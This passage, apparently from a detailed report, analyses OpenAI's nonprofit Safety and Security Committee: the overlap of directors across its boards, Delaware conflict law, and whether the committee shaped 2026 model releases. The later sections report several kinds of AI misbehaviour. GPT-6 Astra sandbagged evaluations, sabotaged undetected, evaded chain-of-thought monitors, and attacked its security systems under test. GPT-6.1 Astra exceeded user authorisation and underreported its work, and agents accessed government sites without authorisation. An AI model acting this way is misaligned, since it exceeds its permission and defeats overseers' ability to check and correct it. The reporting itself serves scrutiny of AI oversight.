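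The coalition's objection to the Foundation's warrant has received less attention. The warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises steeply, so it could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. The coalition worried that the warrant "might bias the SSC's determinations regarding model deployment". Adding Foundation-only directors would not remove this incentive, because the warrant belongs to the Foundation itself. The mission-only rule would not remove it either, because that rule binds only the PBC's directors.

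The other doubt was whether four part-time committee members could oversee a company with thousands of employees. Whitmer said that leaving the work to "four volunteer corporate directors" would be "a big failure mode". Wiblin thought that dozens of technical advisers would not be excessive. The Foundation can call on PBC employees under its support agreement, which should give the committee expertise quickly, but those employees would be helping to review their own employer.

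Summarizing the coalition's position, Calvin told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be "words on paper", and he did not think anyone yet knew which it would be.

A view this conditional is difficult to refute, because almost any outcome can be put down to good or bad implementation. The coalition partly solved the problem by publishing five signs to look for over the following year:

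- Dual directors keep their two sets of duties apart, and OpenAI reports publicly on how they do it.
- The Foundation appoints a new, independent director with expertise in its oversight work.
- The Foundation hires a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC, which would rule out Altman.
- The committee gets full-time staff and consulting experts.
- OpenAI becomes more open, for instance by publishing the 2024 consent, the terms of the warrant and its plans for the "stop-and-assist" promise in its Charter. Under that promise OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead.

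The coalition expects the committee's powers to have real effect if OpenAI does these things, and expects the committee to become a rubber stamp if OpenAI does not. This view would be weakened if an understaffed committee with mostly dual directors repeatedly caught dangers that management had missed, or if OpenAI did everything on the list and the committee still approved whatever management proposed.

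By September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still describing the restructuring as "a major loss for the public". The coalition saw "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to oversee the business, but found no sign of dedicated oversight staff, no chief executive and no second Foundation-only director. It rated OpenAI "compliant" on the halt power but "potentially noncompliant" on the mission-only rule, because the year's incidents made it doubt that the PBC was putting safety first in practice. Christiano was appointed as the second Foundation-only director after that review.

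The coalition also objected to an answer Taylor gave in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The coalition took this to mean that Taylor, who chairs both boards, had forgotten what he promised the attorneys general. But the question was about research staff, and a committee can oversee safety work without doing research. Taylor's answer is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the committee, though it suggests he doesn't see oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

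### Weissman and other critics of the settlement

Weissman objects to the nonprofit's conduct. On the day the deal closed, he granted in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that the Foundation would have formal control of the business. But he saw the deal as an attempt to "entrench the status quo", with the nonprofit "at the beck and call" of the company. His reason, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, was that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

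The argument is that if a nonprofit really controls a business, it should at some point have made the business do something it would not have chosen to do by itself. Weissman could find no such case, although the nonprofit had held much wider powers since 2019 than the ones it kept. A document that confirms only some of those powers therefore gives no reason to expect a change. Kolter has said that the agreements largely preserve existing authority. OpenAI might offer that remark as reassurance, but it also fits this argument well.

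Weissman had made similar arguments all year. When OpenAI abandoned its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025, he called the announcement "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo", according to Public Citizen. Before the closing, he argued that the nonprofit would work as a "corporate foundation" for the benefit of the business, and that it should be dissolved and its assets given to new charities. He also warned that the proposed share structure would shield the company from the shareholder discipline that ordinary listed firms face (Public Citizen). This is similar to the coalition's footnote about entrenchment. The special shares protect the mission if the directors are faithful to it, but otherwise they protect management.

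The dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is the obvious counterexample to Weissman's claim, though his return can be read as support for it. Orson Aguilar, director of the advocacy nonprofit LatinoProsperity, read it that way in CalMatters. Members of the nonprofit board quit or lost influence after the attempt, and he was not persuaded that the settlement had changed anything meaningful. But removing a popular chief executive is a much larger demand than another month of tests, and employees who rallied behind Altman might accept a delay without much complaint.

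Aguilar's organization belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which is also a member, objected that the same people could serve on both boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she said. The coalition wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit. It pointed to Blue Cross of California as a precedent. Blue Cross, a nonprofit insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

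A clean separation would have produced a charity with no reason to protect OpenAI's business. But the public might have lost the committee, because if the new charity had received only money or ordinary shares, as in the Blue Cross case, it would have had no authority to stop a launch. Critics who prefer this remedy must therefore think either that the power to halt launches is worth very little or that an independent charity could have negotiated something similar.

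Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence to be effective. He hoped that "a truly independent body" would protect the mission better than one that felt any pull toward profits. His view is harder to classify, but it is closer to Not For Private Gain's than to Weissman's because he wanted to repair the committee.

If Weissman is right, the committee will never hold out against management over a commercially important launch. It may ask questions and get short delays that do the company little harm, and the Foundation's grants will tend to suit the company's interests. If the committee stopped even one important release over management's objections, that would be strong evidence against him. In May 2026, more than six months after Weissman said there was no evidence, Kolter testified about two formal requests for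 delay. His testimony weakens Weissman's claim as worded. But Kolter also testified that the committee met no pushback, so the delays don't show what would happen if management resisted.

### The four disputed questions

The disagreement comes down to four questions about how the arrangement works in practice. A favorable answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a fully independent committee could still hear about a problem too late.

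1. Are the committee's members independent of the PBC's directors? At closing, three of the four were PBC directors themselves. Bell regards that as a conflict in itself. Whitmer thinks it depends on the people, and he sees one possible advantage: a director on both boards who decides as a Foundation director that a model should wait does not have to persuade a separate group of PBC directors. The attorneys general settled for annual training in the two sets of duties and a second Foundation-only director within a year. What matters is how dual directors behave when their duties conflict.

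2. Is the committee willing to stop a release that management wants? A delay that management readily accepts is consistent with all three views, because it may mean that the executives respect the committee or that the committee asks only for what they will tolerate. The revealing case would be a costly delay that management opposed.

3. Does the committee know about dangers before a release? This matters most to the coalition, which fears that even determined members will depend on what the PBC chooses to tell them. The attorneys general relied on Kolter's access to the PBC's board meetings and papers. Weissman's argument hardly needs an answer, since a committee that served the business would not act on a warning anyway. After the Hugging Face attack, the coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to keep models contained.

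4. Can anyone outside OpenAI enforce the conditions? Jennings and Bonta say they can go to court. The coalition reads their authority broadly and thinks they could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, which would make the committee's inaction open to challenge as well as the PBC's disobedience. Bonta's suit does not obviously test that reading. Xinhua reports claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance provisions, which a state can bring against companies that have no nonprofit parent or safety committee. If he wins, he will have shown that California can restrain OpenAI, but possibly without relying on the committee's powers at all.

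## Whether shared directors weaken the committee

In September 2026, all nine members of the PBC's board were also directors of the Foundation, whose board supplies the committee's members. How much this overlap weakens the committee depends on the votes of the few Foundation directors who are not on the PBC's board. It also depends on how the shared directors act when the Foundation's interests conflict with the company's.

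### Who sits on which board

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026: Bret Taylor (the chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter were dual directors, who sit on both boards.

The number of shared directors on closing day, 28 October, is slightly uncertain. *What Is OpenAI*, a StartWebTools web guide and not a strong source, also names Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director under the October 2025 arrangement. If he was still a director then, the overlap was probably eight of nine instead of seven of eight. In either case, Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards.

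On 21 July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who would serve on both boards. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, a financial services company. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, but not the PBC's.

| Date | Foundation directors | Dual directors | Foundation-only directors |
|---|---|---|---|
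| Closing, 28 October 2025 | 8 (9 with Summers) | 7 (8 with Summers) | Kolter |
| After 21 July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Kolter |
| After Christiano's appointment, September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Kolter, Christiano |

There is no sign of a further change by early December 2026.

The committee's present membership is less certain. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 it consisted of Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Just after the closing, Fortune reported that there were three members besides Kolter, all on the OpenAI board, but named only Nakasone. Inside Philanthropy still described Nakasone as a member in August 2026. D'Angelo and Seligman were still on the Foundation's board in September 2026 and probably kept their committee seats. If so, the committee has five members, including Christiano, and three of them are dual directors.

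### What two votes can do

The California memorandum does not specify how the committee votes or who chooses its members. The arithmetic below assumes the five members just named and Delaware's default rules, under which each director has one vote, a majority of members is a quorum, and decisions need a majority of those present. The Foundation's bylaws or the committee's unpublished founding document could set different rules.

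When all eleven members of the Foundation board attend, a motion needs six votes to pass. Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine dual directors to join them to pass or block a motion. The dual directors can outvote them on any question that goes to the full board, including whether to sue the PBC, replace its directors or renegotiate the committee's contract with it.

The two have a better position on the committee. How much better depends on whether the PBC can go ahead with a release unless the committee votes to stop it, or must wait for the committee to approve it.

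| Aim of the Foundation-only members, all present | Dual directors they needed on a committee of four | Dual directors they need on a committee of five |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a vote to halt a release | 2 | 1 |
| Stop a vote to approve a release | 1 | 1 |

Before September 2026, a halt needed three of four votes, so Kolter had to persuade two dual directors. A halt now needs three of five, so he and Christiano have to persuade only one. Christiano's vote makes less difference when the committee is deciding whether to approve a release. Previously, Kolter and one dual director could block approval with a tie. Now the three dual directors can approve a release together, so Kolter and Christiano still have to persuade one of them to block it.

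Attendance could change the result. If one dual director misses the meeting and the remaining members split evenly, the committee neither approves the release nor halts it. If two dual directors are absent, Kolter and Christiano have a majority.

The dual directors also have a say in who sits on the committee. Under Delaware's default rules, a board appoints the members of its own committees, so the Foundation's board could presumably add or replace members by majority vote. It has less freedom over the chair, who cannot be a PBC director. If the board removed Kolter as chair, Christiano would be the only eligible replacement unless a dual director gave up their PBC seat or the board recruited someone new. But the board apparently chooses its own new directors, so the dual directors can decide who becomes the Foundation-only director meant to check them.

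The Foundation could shift the balance on the committee quite easily. If just one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman left the PBC's board and stayed at the Foundation, three of the committee's five members would be Foundation-only. For the full board to have a Foundation-only majority, four dual directors would have to leave the PBC's board. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain suggested that directors might find it too difficult to separate their two loyalties. It considered the board's willingness to recognize and fix that problem one of the most important tests of whose side the board was on.

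### Reviewing one's own decisions

The simplest objection to the overlap is that people are poor judges of plans they have already supported. Suppose management tells the PBC's board in February that a model is ready, and the directors back a launch on 1 March. The committee then meets to decide whether the launch is safe. Three of its five members have already heard management's case, in a meeting where delay seemed like a drawback, and agreed with it. They can still change their minds, particularly if Kolter has found something new, but they would have to reverse a position they took only a few days earlier.

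The problem gets worse if the PBC defies the committee. The Foundation's remedy is to discipline or dismiss the PBC's directors, but nine of the eleven people who would vote on that are PBC directors themselves.

Several directors also have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

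| Director | Tie that the coalition identified |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
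| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

Some of these ties are much stronger than others. Sierra builds its products with OpenAI's models and Poe gives its users access to them, so both companies presumably want better models soon. OpenAI's services are probably a small expense for a large bank. A bank might even prefer a slower release of a model that was good at breaking into computer systems, since banks are obvious targets.

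D'Angelo appears to be the only one of the six on the committee. The ties are therefore weaker evidence of how the committee would vote on a launch than of whether the full board would defend the committee afterwards.

They also raise a question about whether most of the PBC's own directors are independent, as the California Attorney General required. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides which relationships are that serious. OpenAI describes every director on its June 2026 list except Altman as independent. A stricter test that ruled out everyone with a tie in the table would leave only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman, three of the nine PBC directors. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this condition. That seems fair if it means that the condition's purpose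 may not be met, but OpenAI has a good defense on the wording, which leaves the judgment to the PBC's board.

The memorandum also requires the PBC to have conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. The coalition found no public confirmation that the three committees existed, and OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

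The July 2026 appointments did not reduce the overlap between the two boards. With three months left to find a second Foundation-only director, the Foundation recruited two bank chief executives, Vélez and Vince, and made both dual directors. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports the appointments alongside a possible stock market debut in 2027. The PBC could have gained their financial experience, which is useful to a company that plans to list its shares, without the Foundation giving them seats on its own board. Those seats reduced Kolter's share of the Foundation board's votes from one in eight to one in ten.

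### Serving two companies under Delaware law

The mission-only rule addresses part of the concern about shared directors. Foundation directors must always serve the mission, and PBC directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A director who sits on both boards therefore has the same duty in both roles when voting on a dangerous model.

Delaware's leading case on divided loyalties is *Weinberger v. UOP*, decided by the state's Supreme Court in 1983. Signal owned 50.5 percent of UOP and wanted to buy out the other stockholders. Two men who sat on both boards used UOP's internal information to write a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal offered $21, and nobody showed the study to UOP's outside directors. The court held that a person who directs two companies owes full loyalty to each, and that people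 on both sides of a deal must be able to prove it was fair.

The two men could not serve both companies because each dollar that Signal saved was a dollar lost to UOP's other stockholders. Thirty years later, in the 2013 case *In re Trados*, Delaware's Court of Chancery considered directors who owed duties both to a start-up and to the venture capital funds behind it. The court reasoned that a person who owes duties to two parties has no conflict if the parties' interests are aligned, but it found that the interests in that case had diverged.

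On a plain safety question, the reply based on the mission-only rule is right about the directors' legal duty. The rule matters because outside investors hold most of the PBC. If the parent owned all of it, the directors would already be expected under Delaware law to manage the business for the parent's benefit. Because there are other investors, the directors need special authority to do that at those investors' expense, and the charter gives them that authority on safety.

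The conflict remains for decisions that nobody has yet recognized as safety decisions. If management proposes to cut outside testing from six weeks to three, the proposal might reach the PBC's board as an item about the launch schedule. As a committee member, a dual director ought to object to that description, but one who accepts it may weigh the stockholders' interest in an earlier launch.

Agreements between the two organizations are closer to the facts of *Weinberger*. Under the support agreement, the PBC pays for each extra engineer it provides to the Foundation but cannot use that engineer itself, and the dual directors are on both sides of the agreement. They would be on both sides again if new investors asked for a narrower approval right, although the mission-only rule might govern the PBC's side of that negotiation because the contract is so closely connected with safety.

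The court in *Weinberger* described two ways to handle such a conflict. The dual directors can take no part in the matter, or independent directors can negotiate for the weaker side. The Foundation would probably need independent negotiators, since it depends on the PBC for money and expertise. Until September 2026, its only candidate was Kolter. Delaware's statute on conflicted transactions, as amended in 2025, can protect a deal from challenge even when most of a board is conflicted, but only if a committee of at least two disinterested directors has approved or recommended it. Kolter and Christiano could form such a committee if the statute applies to a nonprofit as it does to a business and neither man has a conflict of his own.

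Kolter and Christiano would also need their own lawyers. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board had separate counsel. If the same lawyers advised both the Foundation and the PBC, Kolter and Christiano would have to rely on the PBC's lawyers to learn what the Foundation could demand.

*Weinberger* and *Trados* concerned stockholders, and the Foundation has none. But in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court applied corporate standards to the directors of a family's charitable foundation and added that they have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. A Foundation director who decided a safety question based on the company's timetable would therefore fail in that duty, whatever other posts he or she held.

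None of this addresses directors' private interests. The mission-only rule limits what D'Angelo may consider when he votes as a PBC director, but Quora would still benefit from an early release. Delaware courts treat a director's personal stake separately from a conflict between two duties, and ask whether the stake is large enough to affect that director's judgment. Under that test, Taylor's and D'Angelo's ties deserve more scrutiny than those of the two bankers.

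### What dual directors know

Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* described a practical advantage of sharing directors, which is that it avoids "fragmented governance". The phrase appears to be the reporter's own, and the article wrongly placed Kolter on both boards, but the idea is reasonable. A separate Foundation board might meet four times a year, hear a prepared presentation and know little about how the business works. As PBC directors, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman hear about delays, budgets and staff departures, so they can recognize when a safety briefing leaves something out.

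As PBC directors, the dual members also have the right under Delaware law to inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role. One of them could use it to ask for a test report that nobody has circulated, which Kolter's observer rights do not let him demand.

In *Weinberger* the court objected to directors who took one company's information and used it for the other. A dual director who takes a worrying test result from the PBC to the committee does something outwardly similar, but for a different purpose. Signal used the information to buy shares more cheaply from people who did not have it, whereas the committee would use it to carry out the organizations' shared mission. The California memorandum also provides for the committee's chair to receive the PBC board's safety information, so a PBC director would struggle to argue that the committee should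 not see it.

This advantage matters only if the three dual members ask awkward questions at the company and take the answers to the committee. Having more information does not make them more willing to act on it. The best public evidence that they will act is Kolter's testimony that the committee formally requested two delays. If the committee had four members and acted by majority, at least two members besides Kolter must have supported each request. But he did not say when the committee made the requests, and before October 2025 the directors served on only one board.

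### Training in two sets of duties

The attorneys general addressed the overlap partly through training. Under paragraph 21 of the California memorandum, the Foundation must require directors who sit on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers who are experts in corporate and nonprofit governance.

Under this arrangement, the company trains its directors on when to oppose it. A compliance officer normally depends on the employer's management and board for pay and promotion. The outside lawyers could offset that dependence, but the memorandum does not specify who chooses them or whether they may also do other work for the PBC. The Foundation could easily have appointed its own trainer.

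The memorandum says the training is meant to "ensure that their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests", which could mislead the people who attend. That description is right for Foundation directors, and for PBC directors on safety and security, but not for PBC directors on other questions. A good trainer would spend most of the session on this difference, using cases in which the same person should reason differently depending on the board and the question.

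OpenAI has not confirmed that any training has taken place. The Not For Private Gain coalition presumed that it had, and did not expect a public announcement. It hoped the sessions would focus on managing dual loyalties, but doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep their roles separate. Training may help a director who has not noticed a conflict, but it is much less likely to change the vote of one who has noticed it and prefers the company's side.

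### The condition for a second Foundation-only director

Both states also required OpenAI to reduce the overlap slightly. They used different words.

The Delaware Department of Justice summarized its condition as requiring the Foundation's board to have "at least two directors (including the Chair of the Safety and Security Committee)" who do not serve on the PBC's board. OpenAI had one year from the recapitalization to comply. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described the condition similarly. The California memorandum sets the same deadline but requires "at least one current NFP [Foundation] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board.

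Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline of 28 October 2026, meets Delaware's condition. Whether it meets California's depends on the meaning of "current". If it means a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. If it means a director when the parties signed in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing dual directors had to leave the PBC's board.

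The document gives the narrower reading some support. Paragraph 3 refers to the Foundation's mission "as currently codified", which plainly means as codified at the time of signing. The drafters could also have left out the word "current", as Delaware did. On the broader reading, the word adds almost nothing, because anyone who serves on the board is a current director.

But the broader reading better matches how people have understood the condition. The two attorneys general coordinated their reviews, and Delaware clearly allowed a new appointment. Not For Private Gain treats the two clauses as a single requirement, and in November 2025 it urged OpenAI to meet it by appointing a new director with relevant expertise. A court might well conclude that the states wanted a second person without a seat on the company's board and did not care where that person came from. Bonta could still argue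 for the narrower meaning, since his memorandum contains the word and Delaware's summary does not.

Under the narrower reading, Christiano would not count toward OpenAI's obligation to California, and a director would still have to leave the PBC's board. If that director also sat on the committee, Foundation-only directors would hold a majority, with three of its five seats.

Christiano's status as an observer at the PBC should not disqualify him under either text. Kolter, the committee's chair, also attends PBC meetings as an observer, and California's clause treats him as a director who serves only at the Foundation, since it calls for one more such director "in addition to" the chair. Observing must therefore not count as serving. However, the memorandum guarantees observer rights only to the chair. OpenAI chose to grant Christiano his, and nothing in the memorandum prevents it from withdrawing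 them.

If he had become a PBC director, he would not count under either state's wording. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. But the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a "non-voting observer" at the PBC, and Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* said the same. The Foundation is the better source because it made the appointment.

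Neither state required the second director to know about AI, to be free of commercial ties or to join the committee. OpenAI did more than Delaware required when it chose a safety researcher and put him on the committee.

### Paul Christiano

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When the Foundation appointed him, he was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

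In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the following year and 15 percent over the following three. He described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. One of his reasons was that AI systems might soon do AI research without people, which could make the technology improve faster than anyone could make it safe. He thought this might take several months to several years. He also worried that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was more than theoretical.

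Christiano did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He called his decision "not an endorsement or criticism" of the company's safety practices, and wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members took the problem. He listed "slowing development as necessary" among the steps developers could take, so he seems prepared in principle to use the committee's power.

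His government job also created a conflict of interest. In a footnote to its announcement, the Foundation wrote that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal probably covers only his work at CAISI, the government agency where he holds that title, and he votes normally on the committee. If it also covered his work as a director, he could hardly do his job at the Foundation, and he would have to sit out the committee's discussions of safety tests, which would make his appointment pointless.

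The recusal also covers evaluations of other companies' models, so he would not be judging OpenAI's competitors for the government while helping to govern OpenAI. The footnote does not mention CAISI's general work on standards, which could also affect OpenAI. He seems to have kept his government post when he joined the board. Axios described the post in the past tense, but the Foundation used the present tense and explained how he would handle the conflict.

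Christiano is the committee's second technical expert, and he publicly criticized the industry, including OpenAI, when he joined. He is harder to dismiss as a company loyalist than a director who runs one of OpenAI's customers, but he has only one of the five votes. In his statement he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", yet the committee's proceedings are confidential. If the three dual directors outvoted him and Kolter on a release, the public would probably not find out unless one of the five disclosed it.

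## How the committee has used its power over releases

When Kolter testified about the committee in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported the same number. Kolter added that the committee had many times asked for information or more data "prior to final review", and that these questions had also delayed models. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

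### What the testimony leaves out

Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release. His testimony is better evidence than OpenAI's statements because he gave it under oath in a trial where Musk's lawyers could question him. But he was a director of the organization Musk was suing, and OpenAI's defense was stronger if the nonprofit's oversight looked real.

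The published agreements leave open whether a launch needs the committee's consent, so the informal delays may be more revealing. If a request for more data could hold up a model, management must have been waiting for the committee to finish its review. That is consistent with a duty to obtain approval, but management may have waited voluntarily.

Neither the quoted testimony nor the live report identifies the models, the length of the delays or the committee's reasons. A delay would show that the committee has real influence if OpenAI spent two months rebuilding a safeguard that management had considered good enough, but a two-day wait for a missing test result would be routine.

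The committee gained the power to delay releases in September 2024, about thirteen months before the recapitalization and twenty months before Kolter testified. If each of the two requests was equally likely to fall at any point in those twenty months, there is about a 46 percent chance that both came before the recapitalization, which would mean the committee made no formal request in the first six months of the agreements with the two states. The chance is lower if OpenAI finished more major models in the later months, since the committee would have had more to review.

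Not For Private Gain relied on this testimony when it rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases. The rating is reasonable on that narrow question, because the committee is required to have the power but not to have used it since October 2025. The coalition still asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed a model.

### GPT-5.6 and the August restrictions on Astra

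OpenAI slowed or withheld several models after Kolter testified, but a delay does not in itself show that the committee acted. OpenAI arranged the delay of GPT-5.6, for example, with the White House. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*, OpenAI previewed the family's main model, Sol, on 26 June 2026 to a small group of partners vetted by the government, and opened it to the public about two weeks later. The arrangement began with Altman's visit to the White House on 3 June, and it gave the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation time for further tests. A White House official said, however, that "no such permission is required or granted".

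The next slowdown involved Astra, the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

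OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. It also told the Trump administration that it planned to delay the release. A White House official called that notice voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The restrictions delayed OpenAI's research and required more computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, the company reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running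 the monitored models. It wrote that the stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI did not mention the committee in either post. It described what "we" had concluded and paused. "We" could include the committee but more naturally means management. The July attack on Hugging Face gave management its own reasons to act, and the Preparedness Framework already called for safeguards during the development of a model this capable. The public record therefore supports attributing the August restrictions to management.

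On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. The committee could have blocked the restart if its approval right covers development as well as release. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it asked the committee.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had been preparing for a Critical rating since early August, so the release was less hasty than the two-day interval suggests.

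In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser hardened against attack and combined them to run commands on the computer outside the browser's protected area. It also gained full administrator control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI based its case for release mainly on better behavior and tighter access. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of trials without production safeguards, and Astra never did. At launch, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

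That last restriction is the kind of measure, short of a halt, that the committee can require. OpenAI's account leaves unclear whether the committee asked for it or agreed to a proposal from management.

Other evidence might have led a cautious committee to wait. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

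OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But a model that is good at hiding misconduct may also look well behaved in a test. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added to the limitations listed in its detailed safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified how the temptation test related to Astra's training. If the committee reviewed the launch, its members needed those qualifications before 3 September.

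OpenAI mentioned no committee review of Astra in the September post, the release-day overview or the system card's account of internal use. The omission is a little surprising, because Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model and the company had announced the committee's review of o1 in 2024. According to Not For Private Gain, it also announced that the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

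Even so, the committee probably reviewed Astra. Less than four months earlier, Kolter had described under oath a "final review" of models, and management would have taken a large legal risk by skipping it for this one. How the committee voted and whether it asked for changes are unknown. Christiano took no part as a member, because the Foundation appointed him after the launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

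On 28 September OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that OpenAI wants a model to keep going when a task becomes difficult, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models, but that a persistent model may also go beyond what the user allowed.

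According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), OpenAI's researchers had raised the security concerns. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. It also faced political pressure because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

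This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI refusing to release a finished model on safety grounds, but neither report connects it to a committee vote. Christiano had probably joined the committee by then, and Kolter needed the support of fewer dual directors to stop a launch. That may have influenced management, but the researchers' findings are enough to explain the decision.

On 18 November, two days after California announced its suit, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which comes closer to describing the committee's part. It sets out three stages for a model (research, use by employees and use by outsiders) and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff and "overseen by" the committee.

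Read generously, this extends the committee's oversight to training and internal use, which "halting the release" in the state agreements does not clearly cover. But "may be" commits OpenAI to very little, since it could mean that the committee oversees every determination or only those management chooses to send it. "Overseen" is also weaker than "approved", although the California memorandum requires an effective approval right. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by listing the decisions that cannot go ahead without the committee.

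The same post cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI holds back when it needs more time. There is no public report of a formal committee veto between that decision and early December 2026.

### The rules for a Critical model

A review would naturally start with the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, though the committee may look beyond them. These thresholds concern severe harm, which the April 2025 framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model could do great harm to one company without coming near that definition.

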